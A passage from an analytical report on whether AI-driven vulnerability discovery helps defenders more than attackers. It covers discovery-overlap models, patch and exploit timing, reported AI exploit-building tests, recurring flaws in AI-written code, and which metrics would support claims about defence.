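| Measure | Effect | Works best when | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Prevent most new memory errors | One type of mistake causes many flaws | Strong: memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025 |
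| Isolation | Limits the damage from each flaw | Risky code can run apart from valuable data | Moderate: reports of one type of Chrome flaw fell from 9 to 2 in six months |
| Deleting or disabling code | Removes known and unknown flaws together | Many flaws are in features that few people need | Moderate: tailoring the Linux kernel removed 50% to 85% of the code open to attack |

The Chrome result comes from Site Isolation, which runs different websites in separate processes so that one site cannot easily read another's data. The fall from nine reports to two is based on a small sample, but the same design also covered 94 flaws reported between 2014 and 2018. Isolation does not fix the original mistakes, so it mainly lowers H. It is most useful when a few components, such as those that read files from strangers, account for much of the danger.

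AI may make it easier to delete code. Anthropic used Claude to remove a fifth of the OpenSSH code that an outsider can reach before logging in. If flaws were spread evenly through that code, this would remove a fifth of them without anyone finding them first. The benefit would be larger if the deleted code was neglected and had more flaws per line than the rest, and smaller if years of auditing had already cleaned it up.

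Measures that remove a whole class of flaws take time, so a severe flaw that attackers can already reach needs its own fix now. Scan results can also help developers choose which class to remove next. For example, Anthropic found many memory errors, which is a reason to consider memory-safe code, even though scanners confirm such errors more easily than other kinds.

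## What do bug counts say about AI's overall effect on defence?

A count of bugs found is weak evidence about AI's effect on defence. Fixing a flaw makes people safer only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it, and only if users install the fix in time. Nobody has good measurements of how often these conditions are met, and the public data on attacks do not yet show whether AI scanning has made people safer.

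### From a find to a prevented attack

Five things must be true before a report of a vulnerability prevents an attack. The table follows 1,000 reports through them, using invented percentages.

| Step | Share that pass | Reports left |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw is real | 90% | 900 |
| An attacker would have found it | 10% | 90 |
| The attacker would have used it | 10% | 9 |
| Maintainers fix it | 25% | 2.25 |
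| Users install the fix before the attack | 40% | 0.9 |

On these assumptions, 1,000 reports stop attackers from using about one flaw. If attackers would have found half of the flaws instead of a tenth, and maintainers fixed 90% instead of 25%, that number would be about 16. Multiplying average percentages can also underestimate the benefit, because the steps aren't independent. For instance, a flaw that is easy for a scanner to find is often easy for an attacker to find too.

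The benefit also depends on which flaws developers remove. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and ten of them would account for 90% of future attacks, a skew like the one Allodi measured. A scanner finds 500 flaws, and developers fix them all. The reported count is 500 either way, but the risk falls by about 5% if the 500 include none of the dangerous ten and by about 95% if they include all ten.

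Even a fix that blocks an attacker may not prevent the break-in, because the attacker can try another route. Pesoli and colleagues cite a 2025 Verizon report in which attackers got in through a software vulnerability in 20% of breaches, through stolen credentials in 22% and through phishing in 16%. The security company Mandiant put vulnerabilities higher, at 33% of the cases where it could identify the route. If the flaw they relied on were fixed, some attackers would buy a password instead, and others would look for another flaw, which would be easier to find if many were left.

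### Are vulnerabilities plentiful or sparse?

Schneier (2014) argued in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* that whether governments should report the flaws they find or keep them as weapons depends on how many vulnerabilities there are. If vulnerabilities are sparse, each fix removes one that criminals or a foreign government might have used. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese searchers will mostly find different ones, and fixing those the Americans find will hardly slow anyone else down.

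Geer (2014) argued in *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet* that removing one flaw from six is an improvement of about 15% (actually closer to 17%), while removing one from 6,000 makes no detectable difference. He believed flaws were scarce enough for the US government to buy them all, by offering ten times any competing bid, and then publish them.

The contrast is even sharper for an attacker who needs only one flaw. Suppose the attacker has a 10% chance of finding and using each remaining flaw. With n flaws left, the chance of getting in is 1 − 0.9^n. Fixing one of six flaws lowers that chance noticeably, from 47% to 41%. With 6,000 flaws, the attacker is practically certain to get in, even if defenders fix half of them.

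Schneier thought vulnerabilities were plentiful but still favoured fixing nearly all of those found, because some are much easier to find than others. Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years, and then two researchers found it independently within two days of each other. A program can therefore have thousands of flaws that are very hard to find and only a handful that a typical criminal could find. Vulnerabilities are sparse for that criminal, and fixing one of the handful is valuable, even though they may be plentiful for an intelligence agency with better tools.

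Twelve years later the question was still open. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier writes that the main unknowns in the contest between attackers and defenders include how plentiful vulnerabilities are and whether AI can find the subtle ones.

### Can a lone attacker beat a well-funded defender?

In 2001, the security researcher Ross Anderson gave an example in which having many bugs overwhelmingly favours the attacker. In it, Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, an attacker with a day job, can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the British Army's computers, benefits from 10 million hours of testing a year. Anderson says that after a year Paddy has found one bug and Brian has found 100,000, but there is only a 10% chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug.

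Anderson's total for Paddy is right, but his total for Brian is ten times too high. Multiplying Brian's ten million hours by a million bugs and dividing by a billion hours gives 10,000 finds, so the chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug is only 1%. Anderson also says Brian will find it within ten years, but on these assumptions the chance by then is below 10%. After ten years, Paddy would have ten bugs, and Brian would probably not know about at least nine of them. The corrected figures support Anderson's conclusion more strongly than his own do.

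Anderson considered what might reduce Paddy's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs about 100 helpers to find one in a year, but Brian is no more likely to have found it already. Brian would benefit more if one change, such as a new compiler, removed half of the dangerous bugs, or if the security-critical part of the system were small enough to search completely.

AI offers Brian another possible solution by making every hour of searching more productive, but it does the same for Paddy. The table shows what happens when both sides' detection rates are multiplied by the same factor and Brian fixes everything he finds.

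| Improvement for both sides | Paddy's finds in a year | Share that Brian has also found | Paddy's finds that Brian missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10-fold | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 100-fold | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 500-fold | 500 | 99.3% | 3 |
| 1,000-fold | 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

Paddy has more usable bugs than at the start until the improvement reaches about 650-fold, and then he has almost none. Brian's bug counts would look impressive throughout. At a 100-fold improvement, Brian would find 630,000 bugs a year, while Paddy would have 37 usable bugs instead of one.

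*How Does the Offense Defense Balance Scale* (2019) finds the same rise and fall in a more general model. If the attacker finds A of N flaws, the defender finds D, and their finds are unrelated, the attacker is left with an average of

A × (N − D) / N

If both sides find the same number of flaws, the share known only to the attacker rises to a quarter when each side has found half of them, then falls to zero as both find the rest. The model assumes that no new flaws appear. The paper adds that the defender would benefit if automated tools led both sides to the same flaws.

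### Does wide AI scanning favour defenders?

Chauvin argues that AI will help defenders in the long run. An attacker's arsenal is the set of flaws that the attacker has found and the defender hasn't. When each side could search only a small part of the code, they found few of the same flaws, but he expects most of the arsenal to disappear as AI widens the defenders' search.

How much of it disappears depends on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. In the earlier example, a program has 100 easy flaws and 900 hard ones, and one scan finds about 98, most of them easy. The defender scans the program ten times and fixes the 265 flaws found, about a quarter of the total. The attacker then scans it once.

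| Attacker's scanner | Flaws it would have found before the fixes | Already fixed | Left for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same detection rates as the defender's | 98 | 83 | 15 |
| Equally strong, but unrelated rates | 98 | 26 | 72 |

Fixing a quarter of the flaws removes 85% of what an attacker with the same scanner would have found, but only a quarter of what an attacker who searches differently would have found. Even with the same scanner, the overlap isn't always large. If the attacker also scanned ten times, about 135 of the attacker's finds would be flaws the defender had missed, because each side would find different hard flaws by chance.

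Attackers may also deliberately avoid the overlap. Chauvin notes that they already look for parts of a program that fuzzers have not tested, which they can identify from OSS-Fuzz's public reports. They could use a published list of scanned files in the same way.

Measurements of the real overlap between attackers' and defenders' bugs vary widely. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports an earlier model by Moussouris in which the overlap was 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature software. She concluded that better search tools would drain attackers' stockpiles faster than bounties would, especially for mature software.

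People using AI seem to find the same bugs much more often. Douglas Bagnall works on Samba, which lets Linux and similar systems share files with Windows computers. Bagnall (2026) estimates in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that perhaps a third of the project's valid security bugs are reported by more than one person. Ozment's figure for Microsoft in the early 2000s was 7.7%. Bagnall's estimate is informal and covers only one project. All of these people also chose to report what they found, and attackers might search differently.

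Two runs of the same AI model do not find exactly the same bugs. If both runs found the same number, the figures from Galea Curmi and Wilde imply that the second would repeat 52% to 91% of the first run's finds, depending on the model and agent software. An attacker who reran a defender's single scan could therefore expect 9% to 48% of the bugs they found to be ones the defender's scan had missed.

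In tests by Simecek and colleagues, switching models between passes found only a few more vulnerabilities than rerunning one model. Four passes by the strongest of their small models found 65 of the 95 known vulnerabilities, while one pass by each of the four leading models would be expected to find 68. But all ten models together found 84, so an attacker using all ten could have found at least 19 that the strongest small model missed. Mixing models could also cost less, as twelve passes split among three inexpensive models found 70 vulnerabilities for $66, compared with $128 for the strongest small model's four passes.

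Defenders and attackers seem to find far fewer of the same flaws when the defender has a better model. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three other models the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Attackers limited to those models would probably have missed most of the six, so fixing them may have prevented few attacks at the time.

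Those fixes could prevent attacks later, once attackers have stronger models, which may be soon. Lbath and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, came out four months after selected partners got Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests, GLM 5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. A defender's lead is therefore most valuable if users install the fixes during those few months.

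Chauvin's claim is therefore most convincing for attackers who run ordinary scans with widely available models. It is weaker for patient attackers who choose neglected code or use unusual methods, and these attackers already make the most use of secret flaws.

### Could better discovery help attackers more?

Mathematical models from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University suggest that it could. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, describe the number of vulnerabilities found per week as

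R = C × t^(−α)

Here t is the number of weeks of searching, C is roughly the rate of finds in the first week, and α sets how quickly that rate falls. The total approaches a limit if α is above 1 and grows without limit otherwise. Earlier studies found α between 2 and 4 for a simple kind of fuzzer, and about 0.4 for people who submit bugs to a bounty programme.

Lohn and Jackson imagine one AI system that works ten times as fast as the bounty hunters, and another that starts at the bounty hunters' speed but has an α ten times smaller. They call the second more creative, because it keeps finding new flaws after the easy ones have been found. The table applies their formula, with α = 3 for the fuzzer.

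| Searcher | C | α | Finds per week after one year | Finds per week after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fuzzer | 85.5 | 3 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Bounty hunters | 6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| More creative AI | 6 | 0.04 | 5.1 | 4.7 |

They prefer speed to creativity if the aim is to clean up a program before release, because a fast search of limited scope soon leaves little for others to find with the same method. A creative system never finishes searching, and they warn that it could keep turning up large numbers of vulnerabilities that defenders must deal with and attackers can exploit.

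This conclusion depends on vulnerabilities being plentiful. If searchers still find 4.7 vulnerabilities per week in a program after 520 weeks, Bishop and Bloomfield's limit implies that it started with at least 6,600, unless developers kept adding more. Lohn and Jackson acknowledge that the real number is finite, but expect that this might not matter for many years.

Their discovery model also doesn't calculate how often attackers and defenders find the same flaw. It treats more finds as an opportunity for attackers, whereas in *How Does the Offense Defense Balance Scale* a defender's find cancels an attacker's find of the same flaw. In both analyses, though, better discovery helps attackers while many flaws remain. They differ mainly on whether the search ever comes close to finding every flaw.

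*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) reaches a more neutral result. If AI speeds up the discovery of vulnerabilities, attacks and repairs by the same factor, the number of vulnerabilities open to attack at any time stays the same. Harm could still increase, because attackers who exploit each open vulnerability four times as quickly could cause four times as many break-ins per year.

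### Have attacks changed so far?

Through 2026, neither the time defenders take to fix flaws nor the time attackers take to use them has clearly changed. Lbath and colleagues found no lasting shift in how long vendors took to fix flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative. The median reached a series high of 148 days in the latest quarter, but the data for that quarter covered only six weeks and 28 fixed cases. Google's Chrome team fixed outside reports in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026, compared with 44 in 2025. It fixed those that named an AI system as the finder in 16 to 26 days.

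To study attacks, Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their CVE record. The median delay from record to listing was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Each year, CISA listed 24% to 30% of these flaws on or before the day of the record, with no trend. Public exploit code did not appear sooner either, with a median delay of five days in 2026, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025.

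Attacks have sped up, according to Mandiant's figures, but most of the change came before AI could find vulnerabilities in real software. The average time from a patch to the first observed attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. For 2025, Mandiant estimated an average of minus seven days, meaning attacks began a week before the patch.

Lbath and colleagues see two possible explanations for the lack of change in 2026. Defenders may have absorbed a much larger number of severe findings without slowing down. Or attackers may not yet be using AI widely, or may be using it in ways the catalogues don't capture. The records don't show which explanation is right, and both could be partly true.

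The measures would also miss some important changes. The delay before CISA lists a flaw could stay at a few days while the number of victims per flaw doubled or halved. The 2026 figures for this delay cover only records published up to mid-July, about three months after Project Glasswing began. Even if AI scanning had prevented many attacks by then, the flaws that attackers never got to use would not be on CISA's list.

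Attack counts are also hard to interpret, because a rise in recorded attacks could come from AI helping attackers or from defenders getting better at noticing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that AI is contributing to faster and larger attacks, but that its exact effect on how often attacks happen is unknown.

### Can a fix make users less safe?

Rescorla warned that published fixes alert attackers. That warning matters more now because AI can quickly compare the old and new code and turn the difference into an exploit. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* reports that Mythos Preview produced its first working demonstration for a Windows flaw within 31 minutes, and that the slowest of its eight full Windows exploits took about 5.7 hours. Given 18 Firefox security patches, it built eight exploits that could run an attacker's code.

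Users take far longer than that to update. According to studies cited by Lbath and colleagues, silent automatic updates reached half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual ones. In large organisations, a patch for software on users' computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of those computers. Chauvin points out that many internet-connected devices and industrial systems never get updates at all. He expects this to make 2026 and 2027 difficult even if AI eventually favours defenders.

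Reporting a flaw can increase or reduce break-ins, depending on how many machines install the fix before attackers exploit the flaw. Suppose a million machines run a program with a hidden flaw. If nobody reports it, there is a 5% chance that attackers will find it and break into 200,000 machines, so the expected number of break-ins is 10,000. If a defender reports it and the vendor publishes a fix, there is a 50% chance that attackers will turn the fix into an exploit. The expected number of break-ins would be 50,000 if attackers could reach 100,000 machines that had not updated, but 5,000 if automatic updates left only 10,000 machines exposed.

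Lohn and Jackson also conclude that installing patches faster matters more than writing them faster. In the data they used, 78% of patches existed before the flaw became public. Their fitted curves imply that the others took an average of about 29 days to write, and that machines then took an average of 144 days to install them. If attackers had an exploit immediately, a typical machine would be exposed for about 173 days. Writing patches instantly would cut that to 144 days, while installing them five times as fast would cut it to 58.

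They estimated that, if exploits arrived at the usual speed, the share of machines open to attack through one of these late-patched flaws would peak at 41% after 55 days. Their data predate AI scanning, so the current figures may differ, but even a large error would not make the 29-day delay longer than the 144-day one.

More discovery can also overload the people who install fixes. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models an organisation whose systems depend on one another and whose staff sort reports less accurately when they have too many. It finds that faster discovery alone is not a sufficient defence. If staff can handle 100 fixes a month, an increase from 60 to 90 fixes makes the organisation safer, but an increase to 120 adds 20 a month to a backlog that may include the fix for the most dangerous flaw.

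### How many flaws does AI-written code add?

Nobody appears to have measured how many vulnerabilities AI-written code adds to the world's software each year. This is a serious gap, because if AI doubled the rate at which new flaws appear, defenders would have to remove flaws twice as fast to keep the total the same.

The evidence is better on what kinds of flaws AI writes. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) had models build web applications and checked whether the same visible features led to the same hidden flaws. This recurrence measure reached 51% for Gemini 3 Pro. Nearly half of the vulnerabilities from another model, Composer, still appeared when the researchers reworded the request. Flaws also recurred across unrelated kinds of application, which suggests they come from how a model tends to write code.

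This weakens one of Schneier's reasons for optimism. He expects people to have AI write small programs for their own use, which he calls instant software. He thinks such programs are generally full of vulnerabilities today, but that outsiders usually can't see their code and many will exist only briefly. If the flaws follow from the model that wrote a program and the program's visible features, an attacker may be able to guess them without seeing the code, and the same guess could work against thousands of separately written programs.

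Recurring flaws are also easier to remove in bulk. A developer who knows that a model often omits a particular permission check can add it to every program the model writes, and the model's maker can train the model to stop making the mistake. In 2014, Geer noticed machine-written web applications, some with 20,000 variables, and said that machine-made flaws might change his view of whether vulnerabilities were scarce, though he couldn't say in which direction. The direction is still unclear, because AI-written code could make flaws more plentiful while leaving fewer distinct mistakes to correct.

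### Which figures would support a claim that AI has helped defence?

Pesoli and colleagues propose that any AI vulnerability campaign report at least the number of candidates before and after removing duplicates, the number of accepted findings, the cost of failed runs, and the hours that reviewers and maintainers spent. These figures would show the resources a campaign used and how much of its output was real. They cover nothing after the patch, so they are not enough to support a claim about defence as a whole.

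| Step | Figure to publish | Result that would weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw was real | Accepted vulnerabilities per report, by severity | Maintainers reject most reports or rate them as minor |
| An attacker would have found it | Share that a separate team also finds with a different model and harness | Almost none, so attackers would probably have missed them too |
| An attacker would have used it | Attempted attacks on these flaws and on similar flaws of the same age | Attackers ignore them even on machines without the fix |
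| Maintainers fixed it | Share fixed after 30 and 90 days | Most remain open |
| Users installed the fix | Share of exposed machines updated after 30 and 90 days | Exploits appear while most machines are still exposed |
| The gain lasted | New vulnerabilities added per year, and how many came from AI-written code | Developers add them as fast as scanners remove them |

The second row is ambiguous, because a very high overlap could also mean that someone else would soon have reported the flaw anyway. The most valuable flaws to find are those that attackers would otherwise have found before any other defender did.

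A claim that AI helps defenders overall needs evidence from trends in attacks and losses as well as bug counts. Schneier's *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* describes a framework by Jason Healey and Tarang Jain that sorts security statistics into threats, vulnerabilities and consequences. Healey and Jain look for trends across many existing reports rather than relying on one number. Bug counts measure vulnerabilities, so a rise in bugs found would support the claim only if successful attacks or losses also fell.

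The best test would be to scan some projects several months before others, in random order, and compare how often attackers exploited each group. The test would have to be large. If 1% of projects have an exploited flaw in a given year, a group of 680 projects, the number Anthropic had reported flaws to by November, would include about seven such projects. Even if scanning cut that to three or four, the difference could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 projects in each group, the same halving would mean 50 instead of 100, a difference that would almost never occur by chance.
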